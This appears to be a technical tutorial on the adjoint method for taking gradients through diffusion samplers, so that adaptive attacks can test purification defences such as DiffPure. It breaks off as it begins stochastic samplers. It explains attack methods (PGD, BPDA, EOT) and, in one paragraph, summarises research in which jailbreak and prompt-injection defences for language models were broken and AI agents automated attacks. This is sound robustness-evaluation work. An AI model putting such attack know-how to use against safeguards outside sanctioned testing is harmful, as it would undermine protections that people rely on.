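# Gradients through diffusion samplers: the adjoint method and its use in testing defences

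## Why an attacker needs the gradient of a defence that contains a sampler

The adjoint method computes gradients through the solution of a differential equation. It finds how a quantity that depends on the solution's endpoint would change if the starting point moved slightly, by solving a second differential equation in the opposite direction. Control engineers and weather forecasters relied on it for decades before machine-learning researchers took it up. One of its newer uses, in security testing, arose because of diffusion models, the neural networks behind many image generators. A diffusion model produces a picture by starting from noise and solving a differential equation in many small steps, using a numerical solver called the sampler.

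Some defences use a sampler to clean every image before passing it to a classifier. Testing whether such a defence works requires attacking it, and the best attacks on image classifiers need the gradient of the whole computation from input to final label, which here includes the sampler.

### Adversarial examples and projected gradient descent

Take an image $x$ with true label $y$, and a classifier $C$. An adversarial example is an image very close to $x$ that $C$ assigns to a class other than $y$. The most common measure of closeness is the $\ell_\infty$ norm of the difference between the two images, which is the largest change to any pixel value. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, testers usually allow a change of $\epsilon = 8/255$, or eight steps on the 256-level scale that image files use for brightness. People hardly notice a change that small,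 yet an attacker can typically use it to make an undefended classifier that labels 95% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly get almost none right. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) concede that such limits match real threats poorly, but defend them as a minimum test because a system that fails it will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

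Testers normally assume a white-box attacker, who has the classifier's architecture and weights and the complete code of the defence. If the defence draws random numbers, the attacker knows their distribution but not the draws. The white-box assumption comes from cryptography, where designers assume that an enemy will learn the algorithm. An adaptive attack is one designed with this knowledge of the defence. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that the system still classifies correctly under a specified attack.

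Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as a maximisation. With $S$ the set of allowed changes and $L$ a loss that grows as the classifier becomes more wrong, the attacker looks for

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L\big(C(x+\delta),\,y\big).$$

Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches for that maximum by repeated small steps:

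$$x^{i+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{i} + \eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_{x} L\big(C(x^{i}),y\big)\Big).$$

Each round computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, moves every pixel by the step size $\eta$ in the direction that raises the loss, and then applies the projection $\Pi$, which clips any pixel outside the budget. The attack usually starts from a random image within the budget. It uses only the sign of each gradient coordinate because, when the change per pixel is capped, the best small step moves every pixel by the full amount. An error in the gradient therefore harms the attack only where it flips a sign, which happens most easily in coordinates close to zero.

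Mądry and colleagues also had evidence that PGD searches well. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much better maxima, though they admitted that isolated ones might exist. Their networks were ordinary classifiers with sound gradients, so the conjecture gives no assurance where the gradient is wrong. PGD and its descendants remain the standard tools, and *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) describes gradient attacks as the dominant approach. AutoAttack, a common benchmark, combines four attacks, including a self-tuning version of PGD.

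Gradients give an attacker an advantage because images have many dimensions. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 numbers. An attacker without gradients could estimate one by nudging each number in turn and observing the output, but each estimate would take 3,073 runs. Automatic differentiation computes all 3,072 derivatives with the compute of a few runs. Carlini and colleagues call gradient-based attacks "by far the most powerful", since the gradient provides much more information than the predicted label.

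### DiffPure: a diffusion model as a defence

A diffusion model rests on an equation that destroys images. Written as a stochastic differential equation, the noising process is

$$dx = f(x,t)\,dt + g(t)\,dw.$$

The drift $f$ is the deterministic part. The term $dw$ is an increment of Brownian noise, a fresh Gaussian draw for each time interval, with variance equal to the interval's length, and $g$ sets its strength. In the most common version, $f(x,t) = -\tfrac12\beta(t)x$ and $g(t)=\sqrt{\beta(t)}$, where $\beta$ grows with time. The pixel values shrink towards zero as noise is added, and by $t=1$ almost only noise remains.

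A second stochastic equation undoes this statistically. Run from a high $t$ down to 0, it turns noise into images:

$$dx = \big[f(x,t) - g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x)\big]dt + g(t)\,d\bar w.$$

Here $p_t$ is the probability density of images noised up to time $t$, and $\bar w$ is Brownian noise for time running downwards. The vector $\nabla_x \log p_t(x)$ is the score. It has as many entries as the image and points in the direction in which the image would become more probable fastest. Nobody can compute it exactly for photographs, so practitioners train a neural network $s_\theta(x,t)$ to approximate it, as *A Review of Diffusion-based Simulation-Based Inference* (2025) explains. *Score-Based Generative Modeling through Stochastic Differential Equations* (2020) gives a deterministic counterpart, the probability flow equation:

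$$\frac{dx}{dt} = f(x,t) - \tfrac12 g(t)^2\,\nabla_x \log p_t(x).$$

With an exact score, both equations give the same distribution of images at every $t$, but individual paths differ. The deterministic equation always turns a given noisy image into the same result, while the stochastic one gives a different result on every run.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, built a defence from these equations. They named it DiffPure, and it is the running example from here on. It is a purifier: it adds noise to an input and runs a sampler to remove that noise before classification. The noising takes one line, because the equation has a closed-form solution:

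$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\;\varepsilon,\qquad \alpha(t)=e^{-\int_0^t\beta(s)ds},$$

with $\varepsilon$ a standard Gaussian draw. The sampler then solves the stochastic equation from $t^*$ down to 0 (this run is the denoising pass), and an ordinary classifier labels the result. Neither network needs retraining, and the design assumes nothing about the kind of attack.

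The noise is meant to mask the attacker's changes. Nie and colleagues chose $t^*=0.1$ for CIFAR-10 under the $\ell_\infty$ budget. With the usual schedule, in which $\beta$ rises from 0.1 to 20, $\alpha(0.1)$ is about 0.90, so the noised picture is 0.95 times the original plus noise of standard deviation 0.32. Pixel values run from −1 to 1, and on that scale the attacker may move a pixel by 0.063, about a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. More noise would mask the attack better, but it would also destroy the picture's content. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, they used $t^*=0.15$. They proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images can only get closer as noise is added. The theorem does not quantify how close they are at $t^*=0.1$ or bound accuracy under attack, so DiffPure relies on experiments to estimate that accuracy.

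The sampler advances in steps of $h=0.001$, which means 100 calls to the score network for a CIFAR-10 image and 150 for an ImageNet one. Numbering the states from $x_N = x(t^*)$ down to the purified image $x_0$, each step computes

$$x_{k-1} = x_k + \tfrac{h\beta_k}{2}\big[x_k + 2s_\theta(x_k,t_k)\big] + \sqrt{h\beta_k}\,z_k,$$

where $z_k$ is a new Gaussian draw. Every operation in that line is differentiable. In principle, then, an attacker can run PGD against the whole chain of noising, sampler and classifier.

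### Robustness that comes from a bad gradient

Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because establishing it requires showing that no attack works. Experiments can only show that particular attacks failed, so the robust accuracy they measure is an upper bound on the true figure, and a weak attack gives a loose bound. If the gradient is missing or wrong, a gradient-based attack such as PGD searches within the perturbation budget without reliable direction. Most images are then still classified correctly, and the score looks just like that of a defence that works.

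*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a single conference that their designers had presented as robust to white-box attack. Seven owed their apparent robustness to what the paper calls obfuscated gradients, which it traces to operations with no usable derivative, randomness at test time, and very deep computation in which gradients vanish or explode. The paper's new attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. Numerical trouble can have the same effect even in a smooth network. In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), classifiers for scanned ballots were so confident that floating-point arithmetic returned gradients of exactly zero, and modifying the loss function made the attack work again.

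PixelDefend, one of the seven, was a precursor of DiffPure. It used a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one before classification. Its designers dismissed an attack on the whole system, arguing that differentiating through the unrolled procedure would take too much computation and that the gradients would vanish. They reported 46% accuracy on CIFAR-10, which Athalye and colleagues reduced to 9%.

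They did so without the true gradient, using backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Write $P$ for the purifier and $v$ for the gradient of the loss with respect to the purified image. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to the input is

$$\nabla_x L\big(C(P(x)),y\big) = J_P(x)^{\top} v,$$

where $J_P$, the Jacobian, is the matrix of all partial derivatives of $P$. BPDA runs the real purifier to obtain $P(x)$ and then replaces $J_P$ by the Jacobian of some simpler function that behaves similarly. Since a purifier returns an image much like the one it received, the usual stand-in is the identity, and the attacker simply uses $v$. This costs nothing extra and often works. It also discards all information about how the purifier reacts to a change in its input, and an attacker may need exactly that in order to slip something past it.

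For randomness the standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT). If $P_r$ is the purifier with random draws $r$, the attacker averages over $n$ independent runs:

$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_r\big[L(C(P_r(x)),y)\big] \approx \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\nabla_x L\big(C(P_{r_j}(x)),y\big).$$

An attack step based on a single run's gradient may work only for that run's noise. The average gradient over $n$ runs points towards changes that mislead the classifier on most runs. The error of this average shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$, and each run needs its own denoising pass. Nie and colleagues used 20 runs.

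Defences kept failing after BPDA and EOT were published, even though nearly every new defence paper included adaptive attacks. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented all thirteen defences it examined, using only existing techniques. These defences came from leading conferences, and almost all had been published with adaptive evaluations. The paper found that evaluators had reused attacks from earlier work without rethinking them for the defence at hand. It also recommends attacking the whole of any defence that is differentiable from end to end, including pre-processing, which is directly relevant to purifiers.

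The closest precedent for DiffPure is in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses* (2022), in which Croce, Gowal and colleagues re-tested nine defences that run an iterative procedure on each input. All nine had overstated figures, and four made an already robust classifier weaker. One of the nine, a purifier called ADP, adds noise to an image and then takes ten steps guided by a score network. Its designers had attacked it with PGD, EOT and the identity form of BPDA, and reported 69.71% robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues pointed out that BPDA was unnecessary because the whole procedure was differentiable. They computed gradients through all of it, averaged them over 200 random runs, and measured 33.7%. They had also switched to a self-tuning PGD, which may explain part of the fall, but the change of gradient probably explains most of it. In *Robust Evaluation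 of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, Lee and Kim (2023) ran both kinds of attack on ADP and obtained 66.91% with BPDA and 33.48% with direct gradients.

Gradient-free attacks are a valuable check, because if one beats a gradient attack, that is strong evidence that something is wrong with the gradient. But they are a poor replacement for gradient attacks here. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that randomised models were the most common class to defeat gradient-free attacks, and DiffPure is randomised both in the noise it adds and in every step of its sampler.

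A better objection is that the true gradient is sometimes a poor guide. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports tests of purifiers that compress and reconstruct images. One resisted attacks that used its own gradients but collapsed under BPDA and black-box attacks, which is the classic pattern of gradient masking. Against another, the true gradients gave the strongest attack or nearly the strongest, except at the doubled budget of 16/255, where a version of BPDA with a trained stand-in network sometimes did better. A correct derivative therefore does not guarantee a good search direction, and a careful tester will also try attacks that don't rely on it. But a tester who has never computed the true gradient cannot tell whether an attack failed because the defence is good.

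Researchers have since had to relearn this lesson with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) broke twelve defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection, with success rates above 90% for most, although most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. Gradients played a smaller part in these attacks, since text is discrete and Nasr and colleagues found reinforcement learning, automated search and attacks devised by people more dependable. The case for gradients therefore applies to continuous inputs such as images, where automated attacks consistently outdid people, according to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*. They also judge that robustness to small perturbations is still largely unsolved.

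AI agents can now automate some adaptive attacks, which Tramèr and colleagues insisted nobody could do. In *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, March 2025), agents broke between 13% and 21% of a set of real adversarial-example defences, depending on the model. A year later, the agents in *Claudini* (2026) devised algorithms for white-box attacks on language models, and these algorithms beat more than thirty existing methods. Automation makes a defence less likely to pass an evaluation only because the evaluator missed something, but an attack that depends on a gradient still needs a correct one.

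### Why ordinary backpropagation runs out of memory

DiffPure's sampler takes ten times as many steps as ADP's, and that is enough to turn a routine calculation into a hard one. Let $a_k$ stand for the gradient of the loss with respect to the state $x_k$. Backpropagation through the classifier gives $a_0$, the gradient at the purified image. The gradient pass then carries it up through the sampler, one step at a time:

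$$a_k = \Big(\frac{\partial x_{k-1}}{\partial x_k}\Big)^{\!\top} a_{k-1} = \Big(1+\tfrac{h\beta_k}{2}\Big)a_{k-1} + h\beta_k\Big(\frac{\partial s_\theta}{\partial x}(x_k,t_k)\Big)^{\!\top} a_{k-1}.$$

The noise $z_k$ has dropped out, because it does not depend on $x_k$. After $N$ steps the attacker has $a_N$, the gradient at the noised image, and multiplying it by $\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}$ gives the gradient at the original pixels. (BPDA with the identity amounts to stopping at $a_0$.)

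The last term contains the Jacobian of the score network, which for a CIFAR-10 image is a 3,072 × 3,072 matrix with over nine million entries. For a 256 × 256 colour photograph, it would have almost 39 billion. Automatic differentiation avoids building this matrix. It computes the product of the transposed matrix and a given vector directly, by passing the vector back through the network layer by layer, which takes about as much computation as running the network. This operation is called a vector-Jacobian product, and the whole gradient pass is a chain of $N$ of them.

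A layer of a neural network typically multiplies its input by a matrix of weights and applies a nonlinear function to the result. The slope of that function depends on the values that went into it, so the software needs those values, called activations, to compute each product in the gradient pass. Ordinary backpropagation therefore stores every layer's activations during the denoising pass and keeps them until the gradient pass has used them. The gradient pass cannot begin until the classifier has produced a loss, and by then the activations of all $N$ network calls are in memory together. If one call needs $M$ bytes, the sampler needs about $N \times M$. An attacker who runs 20 EOT samples in parallel needs 20 times as much memory. Running them one after another avoids that increase but still requires about $N \times M$ bytes.

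By comparison, all 101 states for a CIFAR-10 image fit into little more than a megabyte. Activations use nearly all the memory, but the software could recompute them from the states.

Before DiffPure, designers of purifiers mostly gave up on computing the full gradient. According to Lee and Kim, most treated BPDA as the strongest available white-box attack, since it does not use the purifier's derivatives. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method instead. In the limit of very small steps, the recursion for $a_k$ becomes a differential equation, which a solver can follow from time 0 back up to $t^*$. The solver recovers the states along the way, so it stores neither activations nor states, and memory stays constant however many steps the sampler takes. Using these gradients, Nie and colleagues reported a robust accuracy of 70.64% on CIFAR-10, higher than that of the best adversarially trained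 classifier of the same architecture without extra training data.

They said the result will be close to the true gradient if the solver's numerical error is small. Lee and Kim doubted that it was small enough. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, class the adjoint method among the approximations that can make a purifier look more robust than it is. An attacker therefore needs a way to compute $a_N$ without storing $N$ sets of activations, and then has to check whether the result is the gradient of the program under attack or only of the equation that the program approximates.

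## Deriving the backward equation and solving it for a deterministic sampler

A deterministic sampler is the easier case because the backward pass has no random draws to reproduce. DiffPure's standard sampler is stochastic, but Nie and colleagues also tested one that solves the probability flow equation. Most of what follows applies to both kinds of sampler.

### The adjoint equation

Write $F(x,t)$ for the right-hand side of the equation that the sampler solves (the letter $f$ already stands for the drift of the noising process), so that

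$$\frac{dx}{dt} = F(x,t).$$

For the probability flow equation with DiffPure's noising process, $F(x,t) = -\tfrac12\beta(t)\,[x + s_\theta(x,t)]$. The sampler starts at $x(t^*)$ and ends at $x(0)$, and the loss $L$ depends on $x(0)$ through the classifier. The attacker wants the gradient of $L$ with respect to $x(t^*)$.

The adjoint method obtains it by defining a gradient for every time in between. Let $a(t)$ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the state at time $t$. Moving the state by a small vector $\delta$ at time $t$ and letting the sampler continue would change the loss by $a(t)^\top\delta$.

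Now move the starting point by a small amount $\delta(t^*)$ and follow the old and new paths together. The gap between them, $\delta(t)$, changes at the rate $F(x+\delta,t)-F(x,t)$. For a small gap this is

$$\frac{d\delta}{dt} = \frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\,\delta,$$

with the Jacobian taken along the original path. One nudge at the start produces one change in the final loss. Measured at $t^*$, that change is $a(t^*)^\top\delta(t^*)$. Measured at any later point of the denoising pass it is $a(t)^\top\delta(t)$, and it has to be the same number, because it is the same change in the same loss. So the product $a(t)^\top\delta(t)$ stays constant along the path, and its derivative is zero:

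$$0 = \frac{d}{dt}\big(a^\top\delta\big) = \Big(\frac{da}{dt}\Big)^{\!\top}\delta + a^\top\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\,\delta = \Big[\frac{da}{dt} + \Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top}a\Big]^{\top}\delta .$$

This holds for every possible nudge, so the bracket itself must vanish:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}\Big)^{\!\top} a .$$

That is the adjoint equation. Matsubara, Miyatake and Yaguchi (2021), in *Symplectic Adjoint Method for Exact Gradient of Neural ODE with Minimal Memory*, argue in the opposite direction, starting from the equation and proving that the product is constant. Chen, Rubanova and colleagues (2018), in *Neural Ordinary Differential Equations*, derive the equation by applying the chain rule over a short interval and letting its length shrink to zero. *Symmetry-preserving neural networks in lattice field theories* (2025) derives it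 by treating the differential equation as a constraint and $a(t)$ as its Lagrange multiplier.

The derivation holds whichever way time runs. In the neural-network literature, the state usually runs from time 0 up to some $T$ and the gradient runs back from $T$ to 0. A denoising pass runs from $t^*$ down to 0, so the gradient pass starts at 0, where the classifier supplies $a(0)$, and runs up to $t^*$. The backward equation has the same minus sign in both cases, and only the sign of the solver's time step changes.

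The step-by-step recursion for $a_k$ in ordinary backpropagation agrees with this. For the simplest solver, Euler's method, which computes $x_{k-1} = x_k - hF(x_k,t_k)$, it reads

$$a_k = a_{k-1} - h\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}(x_k,t_k)\Big)^{\!\top} a_{k-1}.$$

Subtract $a_{k-1}$, divide by $h$, let $h$ shrink, and the adjoint equation appears.

One could also solve the equation for $\delta$ alongside the sampler, which needs no stored states either. But each nudge gives the derivative in only one direction, so an attacker on CIFAR-10 would have to follow 3,072 nudges to get the full gradient. *Continuous-Time Meta-Learning with Forward Mode Differentiation* (2022) describes the same trade-off, in which memory does not grow with the length of the path but the matrix of sensitivities may be very large. The adjoint equation carries a single vector because there is only one loss.

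The idea is about a century old. *The Vanishing Gradient Problem for Stiff Neural Differential Equations* (2025) cites a 1919 paper by Bliss on using adjoint systems to correct artillery trajectories. Pontryagin and colleagues made the adjoint state part of optimal control theory in 1962. LeCun in 1988 and Pearlmutter in 1995 proposed the adjoint method for continuous-time neural networks, though Chen and colleagues say that nobody had shown it working in practice. They showed this in 2018 with neural ODEs, which replace a stack of layers with a differential equation whose right-hand side is learned. On handwritten digits, their network trained with adjoint gradients had a test error of 0.42%, compared with 0.47% for one trained by direct backpropagation through a solver. Like a neural ODE, a diffusion sampler is a solver that calls one network repeatedly, so the method applies to it directly.

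### The gradient pass, step by step

The adjoint equation contains the Jacobian at $x(t)$, but the denoising pass has already discarded that state. Chen and colleagues recompute it by solving the sampler's own equation from the known endpoint $x(0)$ with $t$ increasing, which retraces the path.

If $F$ changes with $x$ at a bounded rate, exactly one path runs through each point, so retracing works in exact arithmetic. Chen and colleagues note that networks with finite weights and common activation functions such as tanh satisfy this condition. *Global Convergence in Neural ODEs* (2025) points out that adding the gradient to the system requires no further smoothness, since one can solve for the states first and for the gradient afterwards.

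With Euler's method, the whole procedure for one random draw of the initial noise is:

1. Add noise to the image to get $x(t^*)$. Run the sampler down to time 0 with gradient recording switched off, and keep only the final state $x(0)$.
2. Run the classifier on $x(0)$ and backpropagate the loss through the classifier alone. The result is $a(0)$.
3. Join $x(0)$ and $a(0)$ into one vector, twice as long as an image, and start a solver with it at time 0.
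4. At each step, call the score network on the current state with recording switched on. Its output gives $F$. Pass the current $a$ back through the network once to get the vector-Jacobian product, and delete the activations. Then update both halves:
$$\hat x_k = \hat x_{k-1} + hF(\hat x_{k-1},t_{k-1}),\qquad \hat a_k = \hat a_{k-1} - h\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial x}(\hat x_{k-1},t_{k-1})\Big)^{\!\top}\hat a_{k-1}.$$
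5. Stop at $t^*$ and multiply the gradient by $\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}$ to undo the noising step. This is the gradient with respect to the original pixels.

The hats mark recovered values. Step 4 evaluates the Jacobian at a recovered state at the lower end of each interval, while the exact derivative of the sampler's Euler step evaluates it at the state the sampler visited at the upper end. The two agree only in the limit of small steps. A more elaborate solver, such as a Runge–Kutta method, calls the network several times per step and needs one vector-Jacobian product for each call.

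If the loss also depends on intermediate states, the solver has to stop at the time of each such state and, before continuing, add to $a$ the partial derivative of the loss with respect to that state.

The direction of time causes the most trouble in the code. Many solvers accept only increasing times, so a pass that runs backward in time has to be rewritten in a new time variable. In a neural ODE this is the gradient pass, and the pseudocode for the method in *Scalable Gradients for Stochastic Differential Equations* (Li, Wong and colleagues, 2020) replaces $t$ with $-t$ throughout. In a purifier it is the denoising pass, which Nie and colleagues rewrote in terms of $1-t$. Each such substitution flips the sign of $F$, and the minus sign is easy to lose. Nie and colleagues' published formula for the gradient pass has a plus in front of the Jacobian term, although the substitution in their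 appendix produces a minus. Code based on that formula should use the minus.

Many samplers stop at a small positive time, typically 0.001, because the score can be ill-defined at 0 (Pierret and Galerne, 2024, *Diffusion models for Gaussian distributions*). The gradient pass must then start from exactly that time, in the region where the score is hardest to handle numerically.

For DiffPure's 100 steps on CIFAR-10, the denoising pass makes 100 network calls. The adjoint method's gradient pass makes another 100 calls to recover the states and computes 100 vector-Jacobian products. If a product takes as much computation as a call, as Matsubara and colleagues assume, the total is equivalent to 300 calls. Ordinary backpropagation takes the equivalent of 200 because it does not have to recover the states.

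That count assumes that both passes take the same number of steps. Adaptive solvers choose their step sizes to meet an error tolerance, so the two passes can take different numbers. Chen and colleagues first reported that the gradient pass needed only about half as many network calls as the original pass. In 2026 Vanni and colleagues traced that figure to a bug in the experiment's logging, and the corrected paper gives a median ratio of about 0.8. The ratio can be higher on other problems. *Learning Networked Dynamical Systems via Neural ODE-based Graph Structure Inference* (2026) fits models of objects joined by springs, and its gradient pass took between one and three times as many calls as the original pass. With a fixed step size, as in DiffPure, the tester sets the number of steps.

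The same pass can deliver gradients with respect to the network's weights $\theta$. A small change in the weights alters the velocity $F$ at every moment, and $a(t)$ converts each alteration into a change in the loss, so the total is an integral along the path:

$$\frac{dL}{d\theta} = -\int_0^{t^*}\Big(\frac{\partial F}{\partial\theta}\Big)^{\!\top} a(t)\,dt .$$

To derive the gradient with respect to the weights, one treats them as extra state variables that never change and applies the adjoint equation to the enlarged system. In the code, the solver carries a third block with one entry per weight, all starting at zero. The same backward pass through the network provides this block's integrand.

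Training a network requires this integral, but an attacker who changes only the image doesn't need it and should leave it out. According to Matsubara and colleagues, each additional weight adds another number whose error may exceed an adaptive solver's tolerance, and when that happens the solver takes much smaller steps.

### What constant memory means

The memory needed for the gradient pass does not grow with the number of steps, though it does grow with the size of the state and of the network's activations. The pass stores the current state, the current gradient and the activations of one network call. The solver may also keep a small, fixed number of earlier values, as *New applications for optimal adaptivity* (2026) notes. If the activations of one call take $M$ bytes, the pass needs a little more than $M$ bytes, whether the sampler takes 100 steps or 10,000. Ordinary backpropagation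 through $N$ steps needs $N \times M$ bytes.

$M$ can still be large, because it grows with the size of the network, the resolution of the image and the number of images processed together. If the activations of a single call do not fit in the graphics card's memory, the adjoint method as described here cannot run either.

The spring experiments show both effects. With 10 objects, peak memory was 43 MiB for the adjoint method and 192 MiB for direct backpropagation. With 100 objects, the peaks were 1,879 and 15,954 MiB. The adjoint method made 168 network calls per epoch at both sizes, so its increase from 43 to 1,879 MiB came from the size of the system, not the length of the path. In another configuration with 100 objects, direct backpropagation ran out of memory, while the adjoint method needed 1,873 MiB.

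Matsubara and colleagues measured a similar gap. When they trained a generative model on tabular physics data, the adjoint method used 170 MiB of memory and direct backpropagation used 4,436 MiB. On handwritten digits, the adjoint method used 1,086 MiB, and direct backpropagation ran out of memory on a 48 GB graphics card.

Running times are less consistent. The adjoint method took 5.4 seconds per epoch on the larger spring system, against 3.5 for direct backpropagation, which is close to the expected ratio of three to two. On the physics table it was faster, at 0.74 seconds per iteration against 0.91. Matsubara and colleagues suggest that a program using as much memory as direct backpropagation did there loses time waiting for data to load or for space to become free. In two of their simulations of physical systems, however, the adjoint method took more than twice as long. The reason to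 use it is therefore to save memory, and a tester should expect it to run more slowly.

### A one-dimensional example

One case is simple enough to solve by hand. Suppose that an image is a single number and that clean images follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance $\sigma_0^2$. Noising multiplies the number by $\sqrt{\alpha(t)}$ and adds noise of variance $1-\alpha(t)$, so at time $t$ the variance is

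$$\sigma(t)^2 = \sigma_0^2\,\alpha(t) + 1-\alpha(t) = 1-(1-\sigma_0^2)\,\alpha(t).$$

The score of this distribution is $-x/\sigma(t)^2$, so the example needs no neural network. The probability flow equation becomes

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = \tfrac12\beta(t)\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma(t)^2}-1\Big)x .$$

Differentiating the formula for $\sigma(t)^2$, with $d\alpha/dt = -\beta\alpha$, shows that $\sigma(t)$ satisfies exactly the same equation. The ratio $x(t)/\sigma(t)$ therefore never changes, and the sampler's output is

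$$x(0) = \frac{\sigma_0}{\sigma(t^*)}\,x(t^*).$$

Pierret and Galerne prove the general version for Gaussian data in any number of dimensions. (Their $\beta$ is half of DiffPure's, which matters to anyone comparing formulas.)

The derivative of the output with respect to the noised input is thus $\sigma_0/\sigma(t^*)$, and the adjoint equation has to give the same answer. Here it reads

$$\frac{da}{dt} = -\tfrac12\beta(t)\Big(\frac{1}{\sigma(t)^2}-1\Big)a ,$$

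and its solution is proportional to $1/\sigma(t)$. Starting from $a(0)$ and climbing to $t^*$, the gradient shrinks to $a(t^*) = a(0)\,\sigma_0/\sigma(t^*)$, as it should. A perturbation of the path is proportional to $\sigma(t)$ and the gradient to $1/\sigma(t)$, so their product is constant.

With DiffPure's settings for CIFAR-10, the integral of $\beta$ up to $t^*$ is 0.1095, so $\alpha(t^*) = e^{-0.1095}\approx 0.896$. Multiplying the derivative with respect to the noised image at $t^*$ by $\sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\approx 0.947$ gives the derivative with respect to the original image.

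| Variance of clean data, $\sigma_0^2$ | $\sigma(t^*)$ | Derivative with respect to the noised image | Derivative with respect to the original image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.440 | 0.719 | 0.681 |
| 0.01 | 0.336 | 0.298 | 0.282 |

The sampler pulls its input towards the mean more strongly when the clean data vary less, so less of the attacker's change gets through. An attacker who uses the full budget of 0.063 on the pixel scale moves the purified value by 0.043 in the first case and by 0.018 in the second.

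In one dimension, PGD would not notice if the gradient were off by a positive factor, because it uses only the sign. With two pixels the factor starts to matter. Neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar values, so their sum varies a lot and their difference varies little. Let the direction $(1,1)$ have variance 0.1 and the direction $(1,-1)$ variance 0.01, and suppose the classifier's gradient at the purified image is $(3,-1)$, which is $(1,1)+2\,(1,-1)$. The true gradient at the original image scales each part by its own factor:

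$$0.681\,(1,1) + 2\times 0.282\,(1,-1) \approx (1.25,\ 0.12).$$

An attacker should therefore raise both pixels. BPDA with the identity would use $(3,-1)$ unchanged and lower the second pixel, so the loss would rise about 17% less than it could. A gradient pass that omits the minus sign does no better, because it divides by $\sigma_0/\sigma(t^*)$ where it should multiply. This amplifies the direction that the sampler suppresses and gives roughly $(7.7,\,-5.0)$, where the second sign is again wrong.

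A tester can also use this example to check an implementation by replacing the score network with $-x/\sigma(t)^2$. For $\sigma_0^2=0.1$, the gradient pass should return about 0.719. With the lost minus sign, it would return 1.39.

Real score networks are not linear, but *The Hidden Linear Structure in Score-Based Models and its Application* (2023) found that the Gaussian solution largely dominates the paths of trained diffusion models when both start from the same noise. Those paths begin at pure noise, however, and the outlines of a picture form early. DiffPure uses only the last tenth of the time range, where the sampler fills in detail, and Pierret and Galerne found that a Gaussian fitted to CIFAR-10 produces images without much structure. The factors in the table therefore explain the mechanism, but they don't estimate DiffPure's effect on a photograph.

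Nie and colleagues ran the same attack on CIFAR-10 against the stochastic and deterministic versions of DiffPure. Lee and Kim describe this original evaluation as using the adjoint method for both kinds of solver. Robust accuracy was 70.64% with the stochastic sampler and 39.86% with the deterministic one, although the deterministic version did slightly better on clean images (90.79% against 89.02%). Nie and colleagues hypothesise that the deterministic sampler is easier to attack because it adds much less randomness. They may well be right, but the gradient pass for the stochastic sampler also has to retrace a random path. If it does this less accurately, some of the 31-point gap comes from a weaker attack on the stochastic sampler.

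## Solving the backward equation for a stochastic sampler

DiffPure's standard sampler adds a new Gaussian draw to the image at each of its 100 steps. To retrace that path, the gradient pass must remove the same draws in reverse order and follow an equation that leads back to the sampler's starting point. Li and colleagues solved both problems for general stochastic equations in 2020. A diffusion sampler requires only an easy special case of their method, but understanding why it is easy requires the general case.

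### Why the type of stochastic integral matters

Take a general stochastic equation, with time running from 0 to $T$:

$$dx = b(x,t)\,dt + \sigma(x,t)\,dw .$$

If the noise strength $\sigma$ depends on the state $x$, the solution depends on which state the solver uses to evaluate $\sigma$ within each step. With an ordinary integral, this dependence would vanish as the steps shrink, but with Brownian noise it remains. The solver multiplies $\sigma$ by a noise increment $\Delta w$, which has a typical size of $\sqrt h$ over a step of length $h$. This noise moves $x$, so $\sigma$ also changes by roughly $\sqrt h$ during the step, and the choice of state changes each term by an amount proportional to $h$. There are $T/h$ terms, so the total effect does not shrink with $h$.

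An Itô integral evaluates $\sigma$ at the start of each step. A Stratonovich integral, written with $\circ\,dw$, averages the values at the start and end. For the integral of $w$ against itself, with $w(0)=0$, the Itô rule gives $\tfrac12 w(T)^2-\tfrac12 T$, while the Stratonovich rule gives $\tfrac12 w(T)^2$, as ordinary calculus would.

The difference determines whether a solver can retrace a path. The Euler–Maruyama method adds a noise increment to Euler's method and follows the Itô rule. When it solves $dx = x\,dw$ from $x(0)=1$, each step multiplies $x$ by $1+\Delta w$. On the way back from the endpoint, with the same increments and the coefficient negated, each step multiplies $x$ by $1-\Delta w$. A forward step and its reverse together multiply $x$ by $1-(\Delta w)^2$. Over a time interval of length $T$, the squared increments sum to $T$ in the limit of small steps, so the product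 of these factors tends to $e^{-T}$. For $T=1$, the retraced path ends near 0.37 instead of 1, and smaller steps do not remove the error.

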